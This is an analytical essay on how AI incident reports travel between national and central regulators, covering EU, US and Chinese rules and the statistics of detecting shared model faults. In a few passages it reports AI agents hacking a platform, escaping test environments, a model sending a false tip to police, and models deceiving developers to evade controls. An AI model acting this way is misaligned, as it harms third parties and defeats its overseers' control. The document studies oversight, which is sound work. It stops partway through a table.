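# Centralised and Federated Incident Reporting for Detecting AI Failures Across Borders

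## What a shared AI failure is and how reports of it can travel

AI incident reporting is the practice of notifying an outside body, usually a regulator, when an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have long had such schemes, and governments began writing them into AI law in the 2020s. Most of these rules send a report to an authority in the country or US state where the harm happened, but the same AI model can be used in many countries. A small number of models, most from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Can authorities recognise a shared fault if each receives only its own country's reports?

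### A running example

Suppose a company updates a language model that many products run on. After the update, the model sometimes leaves out exceptions when it summarises long documents. In Portugal, a hospital's record-summarising tool omits a warning about a patient's blood thinner, and a doctor prescribes a drug the patient should not take. In Ireland, a bank's assistant tells a customer that a transfer is free without mentioning the condition. In Finland, a system that helps officials decide benefit claims overlooks an exemption for carers, and the agency refuses a claim it should have paid.

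Each organisation sees one odd event and has no reason to ask about the other two. The hospital suspects its records, the bank suspects its help pages, and the agency suspects its claim form.

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, an analysis of AI in regulated firms, Shelby (2026) uses the term "silent degradation" to describe a system that keeps answering on time and in the expected format while its answers get worse, for instance because a supplier has changed the underlying model. Monitoring tools that look for outages will show the service as healthy. Shelby also argues that when a sector builds many services on the same few external models, it acquires a dependency that no single firm can see.

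### The terms

The EU AI Act supplies much of the vocabulary. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions, a provider is the company or body that develops an AI system or model and places it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. A foundation model, which the Act calls a general-purpose AI model, is one on which many separate products run. Often another company, which the Act calls a "downstream provider", stands between the model's provider and the deployer. In the example, this would be the vendor that sells the summarising tool to the hospital. The hospital may therefore not know which model its tool runs on, let alone that the model has changed.

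"Incident" is a less settled word. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) identifies two families of definition. Most policy definitions, including that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, require that an AI system has led to actual harm. Broader ones, such as that of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases, also include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The AI Act's reporting trigger, the "serious incident", is narrower still and covers four listed kinds of harm. Aviation databases reserve "accident" for serious damage or casualties and use "incident" for precursors and near misses, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). The distinction between incidents and near misses matters here because a near miss can reveal just as much about a model. If a pharmacist in Portugal catches the missing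 warning in time, nobody is harmed, but the model has the same fault.

A correlated failure is the same fault appearing in many deployments because they share a component, here a foundation model. Attributing the fault to that component requires evidence, since several systems can make similar mistakes by coincidence. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) hypothesises that decision-makers who share training data or models will produce more uniform outcomes. In its experiments, sharing training data reliably had this effect, but sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how each user had adapted it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even separately developed models may have vulnerabilities in common, since they seem to process information in similar ways.

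A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests, but does not prove, a common cause and justifies investigation. A single missed exception is only an anecdote, but three from products on the same model in the fortnight after an update would be a signal, provided that somebody holds all three reports and each names the model. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm spread across many deployments of one model is one incident or many. If a register files the three reports as separate incidents, it loses the link between them, but it can file them as one only after somebody has found that link.

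### Detection, response and accountability

A reporting system can serve three tasks, which favour different design choices. Detection means noticing a pattern across events. Response means acting on a particular event, such as by switching off the hospital's tool, treating the patient and warning a nearby hospital. Accountability means establishing who failed in a duty and making them answer for it.

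Writers on AI reporting tend to list these aims together. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists awareness of risks, incentives for developers to manage them better, and visibility for regulators who have to respond. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) comes closer to treating detection as the only aim, since it describes the purpose of adverse event reporting as aggregating information that can warn users, inform later regulation and improve practice. The aims also require different information. Investigating the cause of one event requires detailed logs and context, whereas comparing many events requires a few facts recorded in the same form every time.

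The conflict between detection and accountability is clearest over penalties. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, compared the rules of the EU and nineteen countries that host no frontier AI developer. They argue that nobody can enforce a reporting duty without a penalty for failing to report, which makes sense if the aim is accountability. They also found that India deliberately omits this penalty. Its guidelines propose a national AI incident database in which a report carries no threat of penalty, so that organisations will come forward, which makes sense if the aim is detection.

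National authorities have a strong claim to the other two tasks, response and accountability. The regulator already has powers over the hospital or the bank, and firms know where to report. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which deals with models whose weights anyone can download, argues that domestic detection, classification and response have to come first, with links between national systems built on top of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, international coordination also constrains sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiment and can mean long negotiations between countries with different aims. None of this shows that a national authority is the best place to notice a correlated failure. A country could keep response and accountability entirely at home and still share its reports for detection.

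### Four paths for a report

Reports can travel in four basic ways. The table follows the one from the Portuguese hospital.

| Architecture | Path of the hospital's report | Who can first compare it with the Irish and Finnish cases |
|---|---|---|
| Federated reporting | To a Portuguese authority, which may pass it on | Whoever receives copies from all three countries, once they arrive |
| Shared-database reporting | To a Portuguese authority, and at once into a database common to all the authorities | Any of the national authorities |
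| Central reporting | Straight to one body that covers all three countries | The central body |
| Distributed analysis | It stays in Portugal; an analyst runs the same query at every site and combines the results | The analyst, who sees totals but not the reports |

Federated reporting has a relay lag, the time between a report's arrival at a national authority and its becoming visible to others. Some reports may never be relayed, because officials in Lisbon will forward what looks important from Lisbon, and one bad summary may not. A shared database removes both problems while still having reports go to the national authority first. Central reporting bypasses that authority and so loses whatever it would have known about the hospital. Distributed analysis suits records that are too sensitive to move, but somebody needs a reason to write and run a query that would pick out dropped exceptions.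 The time a system loses by splitting its reports can be partly calculated using statistics.

Actual regimes mix centralised and federated reporting. Schwab and colleagues find that the EU combines a federated duty to report to national authorities with central duties for certain providers to report directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

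### Two meanings of "federated"

The word "federated" causes confusion because one of the best-known proposals in the field uses it differently. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses it to describe common rules set by a single government body, such as the federal government. These rules contain minimum requirements, which agencies and other organisations then adapt. The paper proposes collecting three kinds of reports under them: mandatory reports from organisations named in law, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs.

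That proposal is about common rules and includes little on how reports travel. A country could adopt it with any of the four architectures. Reading "CSET recommends federated reporting" as support for sending reports to separate national authorities nearly reverses its meaning, since the main problem the paper raises is fragmentation.

Its best evidence on that point comes from American hospitals. A nonprofit, the National Quality Forum, publishes a standard list of serious events that hospitals should report. More than half the US states have mandatory schemes that draw on it, but some states added, removed or reworded events and others wrote their own lists. These differences have made it hard to assemble a national dataset for tracking trends. Reporting was fragmented even within one country, with one language and one federal government, as much because the reports differed in form as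 because they went to different places.

Dixon and Frase also compare two schemes covering New York. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the same state over a similar period. Some of that gap is probably due to scope, because the voluntary system covers only events that end in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. Still, a more than sixtyfold difference suggests that a central database can be nearly empty.

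### Two borders

A correlated failure can cross two kinds of border, and only one of them appears on a map. The other runs between deployers.

If all three events had happened in Portugal, the pattern would be no easier to see. The hospital would report to a health regulator, the bank to a financial supervisor, and the benefits agency perhaps to nobody outside government. Most countries divide reporting in roughly this way. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 bodies with a role in AI governance, of which 33 were sector regulators and only nine were dedicated AI regulators. A country that reuses an older reporting channel for AI usually keeps the old criteria for what must be reported. An error that involves no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction, such as the bank's wrong answer about a fee, may therefore create no duty to report.

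The same study found that every reporting duty in its sample applies to a single actor and covers what that actor controls. It found no rule requiring anyone to combine reports from different providers or compare them across models. A harm visible only in the aggregate, such as one that reaches the same population through several deployments, "has no addressee anywhere in the sample".

EU law has a concept for harm that spreads over several countries, which the European Commission's text defines as a "widespread infringement". One branch of the definition covers breaches with common features that the same operator commits at the same time in at least three member states. Separate breaches by three deployers using the same model would not qualify, unless the breach were the model provider's own.

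Only the model's provider has links across both borders, since it serves all three deployers directly or through vendors. It may well hear of the problem first, and it then largely decides whether anyone else does. Schwab and colleagues, following earlier work by Gomez and others, describe this problem as detection asymmetry.

Holding all the complaints does not make the cause obvious either. When users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse answers in August and early September 2025, the company eventually found three separate infrastructure bugs. Each produced different symptoms on different platforms, and InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Much the same happened in spring 2026 with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that staff began investigating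 in early March, found the complaints hard to tell from ordinary variation in feedback, and could not at first reproduce the problems in their own tests. The last fix came on 20 April. Those faults did not affect the interface through which other companies use the models, so this was not a correlated failure across deployers. It does suggest that a central body with all the reports, but much less technical access than Anthropic has, could miss a shared fault.

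### What would count as evidence

The question is whether sending reports to national authorities first delays or prevents recognition of a correlated failure, compared with the other three architectures. The most direct evidence that it does would be a dated case in which several authorities held matching reports and nobody connected them, or a pooled database that showed a pattern before any one country's reports could. It would also have to be true that products built on the same model fail together and that their reports contain enough detail to connect them, because otherwise a central system would have no pattern to find.

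Evidence for "no" could be a national investigator who worked out a shared fault from one or two well-documented events and warned everybody else, a central database in which nobody noticed the pattern for years, or a failure that never entered a reporting channel. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives an example of the last kind. A cluster of incidents linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, came to light through intelligence analysis, investigative journalism and independent audits of media. The paper concludes that perfect visibility across AI developers would not have caught it.

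Cases of that last kind are evidence against central reporting as a cure, but they don't support national reporting either. People do report problems that automated monitors miss. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

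## Where AI incident reports go under current rules

A reporting law specifies who must report, which events they must report and which office receives the reports. The texts alone are therefore enough to tell who could ever have reports of the Portuguese, Irish and Finnish cases together. They do not show whether companies comply, which matters more than usual here because most of these rules are new and several have not yet taken effect.

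In the EU, incident reports about AI systems in sensitive uses go to national authorities, while reports about the most powerful models go directly to the AI Office.

### The national route in the EU

The national route applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which come in two groups. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants, scoring credit or deciding claims for public benefits. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices and machinery, and AI in those products can be high-risk too.

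The European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, places the duty to report on the system's provider. For the hospital's tool, the provider is the vendor, not the foundation model's developer. The vendor must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces EU product rules, in the member state where the incident occurred. Article 26 gives deployers a smaller role. A hospital or agency that identifies a serious incident must first tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

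An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count as serious incidents.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, became aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report even if it only suspects a causal link. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for a widespread infringement, which includes the three-country breach by a single operator described earlier. The provider may submit an incomplete report first,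 as long as a complete one follows.

All these deadlines run from when someone becomes aware of a serious incident, and that awareness is hard to gain when the fault is shared. Until somebody at the Portuguese hospital suspects the summarising tool, nobody is aware of an incident in the legal sense and the deadlines do not start. News of similar cases elsewhere would raise suspicion of the tool, but that news would have to come from incident reports. The deadlines can therefore speed up the handling of a known AI failure but do little to uncover one that everybody has misdiagnosed.

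Once a report arrives, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which under EU product law can include a recall. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule protects evidence only in the parts of the system the provider controls. If the foundation model belongs to another company, that company can update it the next day, and the fault may change or vanish before anyone has examined it.

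The article's last paragraph, which is the most relevant to correlated failures, requires national authorities to "immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident", whether or not they have acted on it. They do this through the EU's rapid-alert procedure for dangerous products, in which the Commission forwards notices to the other member states. On paper, the EU therefore has federated reporting with a central copy and almost no relay lag. Once an incident qualifies as serious, officials in Lisbon must report it even if it looks minor locally.

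The central copy is incomplete, though. If other EU law already places an equivalent reporting duty on the provider of an Annex III system, Article 73 requires that provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same applies to AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one. Providers then report injuries and deaths under the other law, such as the medical-device rules. Sparing companies from reporting one event twice is a reasonable aim, but the exemption also means that an AI authority may hear about a refused benefit and not about an injured patient, even when the same model was involved in both.

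Article 73 does not explicitly require a report to name the foundation model. If a national authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, and has made every appropriate effort to get it, the authority can ask the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. Together with the 15 days allowed for the original report, this can take up to 45 days, plus the time the authority spent trying to get the information itself.

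The Act required the Commission to issue practical guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft on 26 September, and its announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), lists early detection of risks first among the aims of reporting. Consultation on the draft closed that November, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

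Every member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, but it is unclear how many of the 27 have an office that could process a report today. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites delays in setting up national governance as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

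### The direct route to the AI Office

The second route applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also tell national authorities, but only "as appropriate".

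Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, but Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, a voluntary text that several large developers have signed, does. Signatories promise a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Under the Code, they should also include patterns from their own monitoring that may relate to the incident, such as data on near misses. This is the closest the EU scheme comes to requesting signals rather than reports of individual events.

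This is fully central reporting, and the duty to report falls on the one company linked to all three deployers. But the AI Office depends on that company to learn of the harm, recognise its own model as a cause and judge the incident serious. That last judgement can be disputed. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI notified the AI Office, but Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, consider it unclear whether the law required this. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that the EU regime does not require an independent outside investigation, so the AI Office may have to rely mostly on the provider's own account.

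The Commission would receive the model provider's reports directly and copies of the national reports. The articles do not specify whether the same officials would read both.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules before they began to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for the uses in Annex III and 12 months for the products in Annex I. The rules will therefore apply from 2 December 2027 to a benefits system like the Finnish one and from 2 August 2028 to AI in a medical device.

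The delay probably means that national reporting under Article 73 starts in practice on the two later dates. Article 73 is in Chapter IX of the Act, on monitoring, while the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, so the Act could be read strictly to mean that the reporting duty began on 2 August 2026, as originally planned. But the duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the delay appears to cover the rules that identify those systems, so hardly anyone would have to report before the later dates.

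As of December 2026, the direct reporting route to the AI Office is open, but the national route is mostly not yet in operation. This is close to the reverse of how EU law is usually described. For now, the EU can provide almost no evidence about how well federated reporting detects AI failures.

The Omnibus also moved supervision of some systems from national authorities to the AI Office. Article 75 now gives the AI Office exclusive supervision where the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system that runs on it. The AI Office also has exclusive supervision of AI in the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates these powers from 2 August 2026. National authorities still supervise several kinds of system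 that would otherwise qualify through a shared developer, including AI in Annex I products, systems for critical infrastructure and some systems that police forces or financial institutions provide.

Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision must send their serious incident reports to the AI Office, within the same 2, 10 and 15 day limits. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the state where the harm happened. If the developer of a foundation model sold its own benefits tool to the Finnish agency and had its European base in Ireland, the AI Office would pass the report to the Irish authority. Article 75 does not require it to inform the Finnish authority as well.

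This change both helps and hinders detection. The AI Office will see every serious incident in a developer's own high-risk products, across all member states, without waiting for national authorities to pass on reports. But where a report goes depends on who owns the product, not which model it uses. A failure in a developer's own tool goes to the AI Office, while the same failure in a rival vendor's tool on the same model goes to a national authority and reaches the Commission as a copy. National authorities can ask the AI Office to look into a system they suspect of breaking the rules, and it has up to four months to tell them whether it will act.

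### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, roughly those that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Fischer and Presta explain that developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The 24-hour report goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, which may be the police.

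The trigger is much narrower than the EU's. The statute covers four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

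A model that gives slightly worse summaries meets none of these descriptions, however many hospitals use it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours and keep essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. In New York, developers report to the state, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees them. Fischer and Presta judge that no case so far of AI agents breaking out of their test environments has clearly met the definition.

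Splitting reports among state channels may do less damage than splitting them among national channels does in Europe. The duty to report falls on the model's developer, so each state with such a law would probably receive a report of the same event from the same company. The bigger obstacles are the threshold for reporting and the lack of reports from anyone other than developers. California does let members of the public, including deployers, report to the same office, but only about critical safety incidents.

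Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, respond to the New York rules by calling for independent incident reporting that covers more than the large developers. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models, running locally, powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. Model companies might not see such a system fail, or notice an ordinary fault in an open model that hundreds of organisations have downloaded.

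### The US federal process

On 9 October 2026 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". They called notification "not optional" but did not define an incident. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement and notes that it left penalties and enforcement unclear.

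The US government is still building a reporting system for AI developers. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force gave the job to Emil Michael, a Pentagon under-secretary. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, and its work builds on an accord with AI companies that President Trump has called "morally binding". At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that there was still no federal law that clearly required companies to report when their AI agents break out.

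A day after that meeting, three federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary guidance with much more precise terms. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, and it defines a control near miss separately. The last three of its ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes channels for sharing both incidents and near misses with all three agencies.

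This guidance covers near misses, so it has a wider reach than Article 73 or the state laws. It is narrower in that it concerns only AI agents that take uninstructed actions, which excludes a summarising tool that does what its user asked but does it badly. It is written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, with deployers only a possible further audience. NIST regards the wider system as unfinished, and its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

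A requirement to report "immediately" can also allow long delays when detection is slow. Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police in July, and that the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of that delay came before detection, so a 24-hour limit starting at discovery would not have prevented it.

*AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes a discussion on 12 November about encouraging deployers in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months for AI companies that report incidents, but this is weaker evidence because it comes from a software vendor's news page. The accounts differ on who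 would report. Both concern security incidents, so a bank whose assistant misstates its fees would still not be covered.

### China

China does not seem to have a general duty, comparable to Article 73 of the EU AI Act, to report harm from AI systems. The interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, are among the closest existing rules. They require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the competent authorities. This duty applies only to illegal content, so it probably would not cover an answer that leaves out a drug warning.

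China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, apply more broadly. They cover network operators in general and include damage from software defects as well as attacks. An ordinary operator has four hours to report a sufficiently large incident to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, while a critical infrastructure operator has one hour to report it to its sector regulator and the police. Provincial offices must forward the most serious cases to the national office within an hour of receiving them.

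This is federated reporting with a fixed limit on relay lag, which neither Article 73 nor the American state laws set. But which incidents count depends on their size, measured by criteria such as the number of people affected and the financial loss. A handful of wrong summaries in different cities would fall below the threshold, although together they might be the first sign of a fault in a model that millions of people use.

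### Reports that cross a border

Apart from the EU's internal relay, none of these rules appears to oblige an authority to send a report to another country. SB 53 allows California to pass reports to the federal government and other state bodies, but has no equivalent provision for foreign regulators. The American federal guidance encourages companies to share information publicly. That information would eventually reach Lisbon and Helsinki, but the company would choose when and in what form.

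Information therefore passes between jurisdictions mainly through companies. A developer might report one fault to regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington under three different definitions of an incident. Each regulator would have only the report it received, and might have to ask the developer what the others knew.

### The running example on each route

The table assumes that every postponed EU duty has taken effect, that the Portuguese patient became seriously ill, and that somebody has linked each event to the AI tool. The days are counted from when that link is made.

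| Case | Who learns of it | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese hospital; the tool is a medical device | Portugal's medical-device authority | The injury and the product | Within 10 or 15 days, depending on how the patient's health worsened |
| Portuguese hospital; the tool is not a medical device | Probably nobody under Article 73 | Nothing | Never |
| Irish bank | Nobody under the AI Act | Nothing, though the customer may complain to a financial regulator | No AI deadline |
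| Finnish agency; an independent vendor supplies the tool | Finland's market surveillance authority, then the Commission | The refused claim, if it amounts to a breach of fundamental rights | Within 15 days, then "immediately" |
| Finnish agency; the model's own developer supplies the tool | The AI Office, then the authority where the developer has its EU base | The same | Within 15 days, then "promptly" |
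| The model's developer hears of the Portuguese injury | The AI Office, if the model counts as a systemic risk | The injury, the model's role and possible fixes | "Without undue delay"; 15 days under the Code |
| US state offices | Nobody | Nothing, because the harm is far below the trigger | Never |
| US federal agencies | Whichever agency the developer chooses to tell | Whatever it discloses | No fixed limit |
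| Chinese authorities | Nobody | Nothing, because the events happened elsewhere and are too small | Never |

Through the national route, the Commission would receive at most one of the three cases. It could learn of a second from the model's developer, if the developer heard about the patient and accepted that its model was involved. The bank's case would not reach anyone who handles AI incidents.

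In this example, sending every AI Act report to Brussels would gain very little, because the missing reports are never filed under the Act. Widening the criteria that trigger a report, or copying in reports from the medical-device and financial channels, would add more. This suggests that national routing is not to blame for every missed pattern, and that the present definitions would limit what a central office could achieve.

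A fairer test of routing would involve different deployers. Suppose that benefits agencies in Portugal, Ireland and Finland all used high-risk tools from separate vendors, built on the same model, and that each agency wrongly refused a carer's claim in the same fortnight. Each country's authority would receive one report within 15 days and would have to notify the Commission immediately. If everyone complied, the Commission would have all three reports about as soon as a central office could. Its officials could still miss the connection if the reports did not name the model.

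## What detection theory predicts when reports are split

Once reports of a fault exist, we can calculate how much time authorities lose by dividing up the reports. The simplest model treats the reports as a Poisson process, in which they arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. The waiting time before an alarm then depends only on that rate and on how many reports it takes to raise the alarm.

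### Waiting for five reports

Suppose a faulty model update produces 12 reports a month, spread evenly over 12 countries, and any office that holds five of them opens an investigation. Assume for now that nobody files unrelated reports.

If all the reports go into one database, the fifth report triggers the alarm. A Poisson count has an even chance of having reached five when its expected value is 4.67. At 12 reports a month, the expected count reaches 4.67 after 0.39 months, so the median wait is about 12 days.

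If each country keeps its own reports, each receives an average of one a month, and the median wait for a particular country to reach five is 4.67 months, or 142 days. The first alarm anywhere comes sooner, because any of the 12 countries could raise it. Its median wait is the time at which each country has a 0.5^(1/12), or 94.4%, chance of still being below five reports, and so a 5.6% chance of having reached five. A Poisson count has a 5.6% chance of reaching five when its expected value is 2.04, which takes 2.04 months, or about 62 days, at one report a month. By then the 12 countries together hold about 24 reports, nearly five times as many as the pooled alarm needed.

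Suppose national authorities pass on every report after a relay lag of 30 days. The pooled alarm then comes at 12 + 30 = 42 days, still before the first national alarm, at 62 days. Relaying loses its advantage when the lag reaches 62 − 12 = 50 days.

These figures assume that reports are spread evenly across countries. If half the reports came from one large country, its median wait would be only about 24 days, and a relay lag of more than 12 days would make the central office slower than the national one. The figures also assume that authorities forward every report. With a 30-day lag, they must forward at least 37% of reports for the central alarm to come before the first national one.

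If each country raised an alarm at its second report instead of its fifth, the median wait for the first national alarm would fall to about 12 days, the same as with pooling. Whether such a low threshold is practical depends on how many unrelated reports authorities receive.

### Adding background noise

Any reporting channel will collect user errors, isolated glitches and harms that people wrongly blame on AI. Suppose each of the 12 countries receives an average of one unrelated report a month, and the fault adds one more. With a threshold of two reports in a month, at least one country would raise a false alarm in about 97% of ordinary months.

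A fair comparison sets the thresholds so that both systems have about the same rate of false alarms. With a national threshold of five reports, at least one country has a false alarm in about 4% of ordinary months. A pooled threshold of 19 gives about the same rate. In a month with the fault, the chance of an alarm is 48% with separate national counts and 87% with a pooled count.

The general rule follows from the fact that a Poisson count with mean b has a standard deviation of √b. Let each of K countries expect b background reports in a period, and let the fault add d extra reports in each. One country's signal, measured in standard deviations, is d/√b. Pooling multiplies the extra reports by K but the noise only by √K, so the pooled signal is

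Kd/√(Kb) = √K × d/√b.

If the fault affects only one country, pooling adds noise from the others but no extra signal. The signal-to-noise ratio is then d/√(Kb), which is lower than the country's own ratio by a factor of √K. With nine countries and four background reports in each, pooling cuts the ratio from d/2 to d/6. This is the same factor of three by which pooling raises the ratio when the fault affects every country equally.

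| Where the extra reports appear | Signal in one affected country | Signal in the pooled count |
|---|---|---|
| Two in each of nine countries | 6 reports against 4 expected: 2/2 = 1 | 54 against 36 expected: 18/6 = 3 |
| Six in one country, none elsewhere | 10 against 4 expected: 6/2 = 3 | 42 against 36 expected: 6/6 = 1 |

A country that expects four reports will get six or more in about 21% of ordinary months, so six reports would not stand out. A pooled count of 54 or more would occur by chance in only about three months in a thousand. When all six extra reports come from one country, the pooled count of 42 looks normal, but that country would get ten or more reports by chance in less than one month in a hundred.

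By the same formula, if a fault affects more than √K of the K countries equally, pooling their reports gives a stronger signal than any one affected country has alone. For the EU's 27 member states, that means six or more.

Dilution comes from adding up the counts, so an office that holds all the reports can avoid it. If each report is labelled by country, the office can test each country separately as well as the total, as drug-safety monitors do when they screen by region. A national authority with only its own reports cannot test the total. Testing each country as well as the total requires somewhat higher thresholds to keep false alarms rare.

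The benefit of pooling also depends on the countries' background noise being independent. A television report about dangerous chatbots might prompt complaints in all nine countries in the same week, with no new fault anywhere. A correlation of r between any two countries' background counts divides the pooled signal by √(1 + (K − 1)r). With nine countries and a correlation of 0.25, the signal drops from 3 to about 1.7. Adding more countries helps less and less because they share the same noise.

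### When nobody knows how many countries are affected

An authority does not know in advance whether a fault is local or widespread. Statisticians study this problem as multi-stream change detection, in which an unknown subset of parallel data streams shifts at an unknown time. Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, simulated 100 independent streams in which the affected ones shifted by one standard deviation. They set each method's threshold so that false alarms occurred about once every 5,000 time steps, then measured the average delay before detection.

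| Streams affected | Alarm from any single stream | Full pooling | Mixture method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 25.5 steps | 52.3 | 31.6 |
| 3 of 100 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| 10 of 100 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| All 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Full pooling took twice as long as separate monitoring to detect a change that affected one stream, and less than a third as long when the change affected all of them. The two methods were nearly equal when the change affected three streams in 100, far fewer than the √K rule would suggest. That rule applies to a plain total, whereas this kind of pooling leaves out streams that have moved in the wrong direction and so includes less noise.

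The mixture method starts from a guess at the fraction of streams affected by the change, here a tenth. It gives little weight to a stream unless its evidence is strong, then adds the streams together. It was never far behind the best method in the table, even when the guess was badly wrong. Xie and Siegmund also ran two versions side by side, one tuned to rare changes and one to widespread ones, and this usually detected changes sooner than a single compromise setting. For incident reports, this suggests that a central office should run local and global alarms together.

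A scheme that is optimal in theory can be slow at realistic settings. According to *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014), adding up every stream's evidence score is asymptotically optimal for every possible subset of affected streams, if the streams are independent and their distributions are known. This result applies in the limit as false alarms become ever rarer. At the realistic settings Xie and Siegmund used, the scheme took 53 steps to find a change in one stream, about twice as long as monitoring each stream separately.

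### What filters do to the stream

The analysis so far assumes that every failure produces a report that reaches an authority, but in practice most do not. If each event in a Poisson process is kept independently with probability q, the kept events also form a Poisson process, with q times the original rate. Statisticians call this thinning. With no background noise, thinning multiplies every waiting time by 1/q.

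The next table returns to the fault that produces 12 events a month in 12 countries. It applies three filters in turn: a severity threshold that passes one event in ten, under-reporting that loses half of those, and missing model names, which exclude half of the remaining reports. A report that doesn't name the underlying model cannot count towards an alarm about that model, and public AI incident records often omit the name. The fractions for under-reporting and missing names are illustrative, not measured.

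| Filters applied | Usable reports a month | Median wait, pooled | Pooled after a 30-day relay | First national alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 days | 42 days | 62 days |
| Severity threshold | 1.2 | 118 days | 148 days | 620 days |
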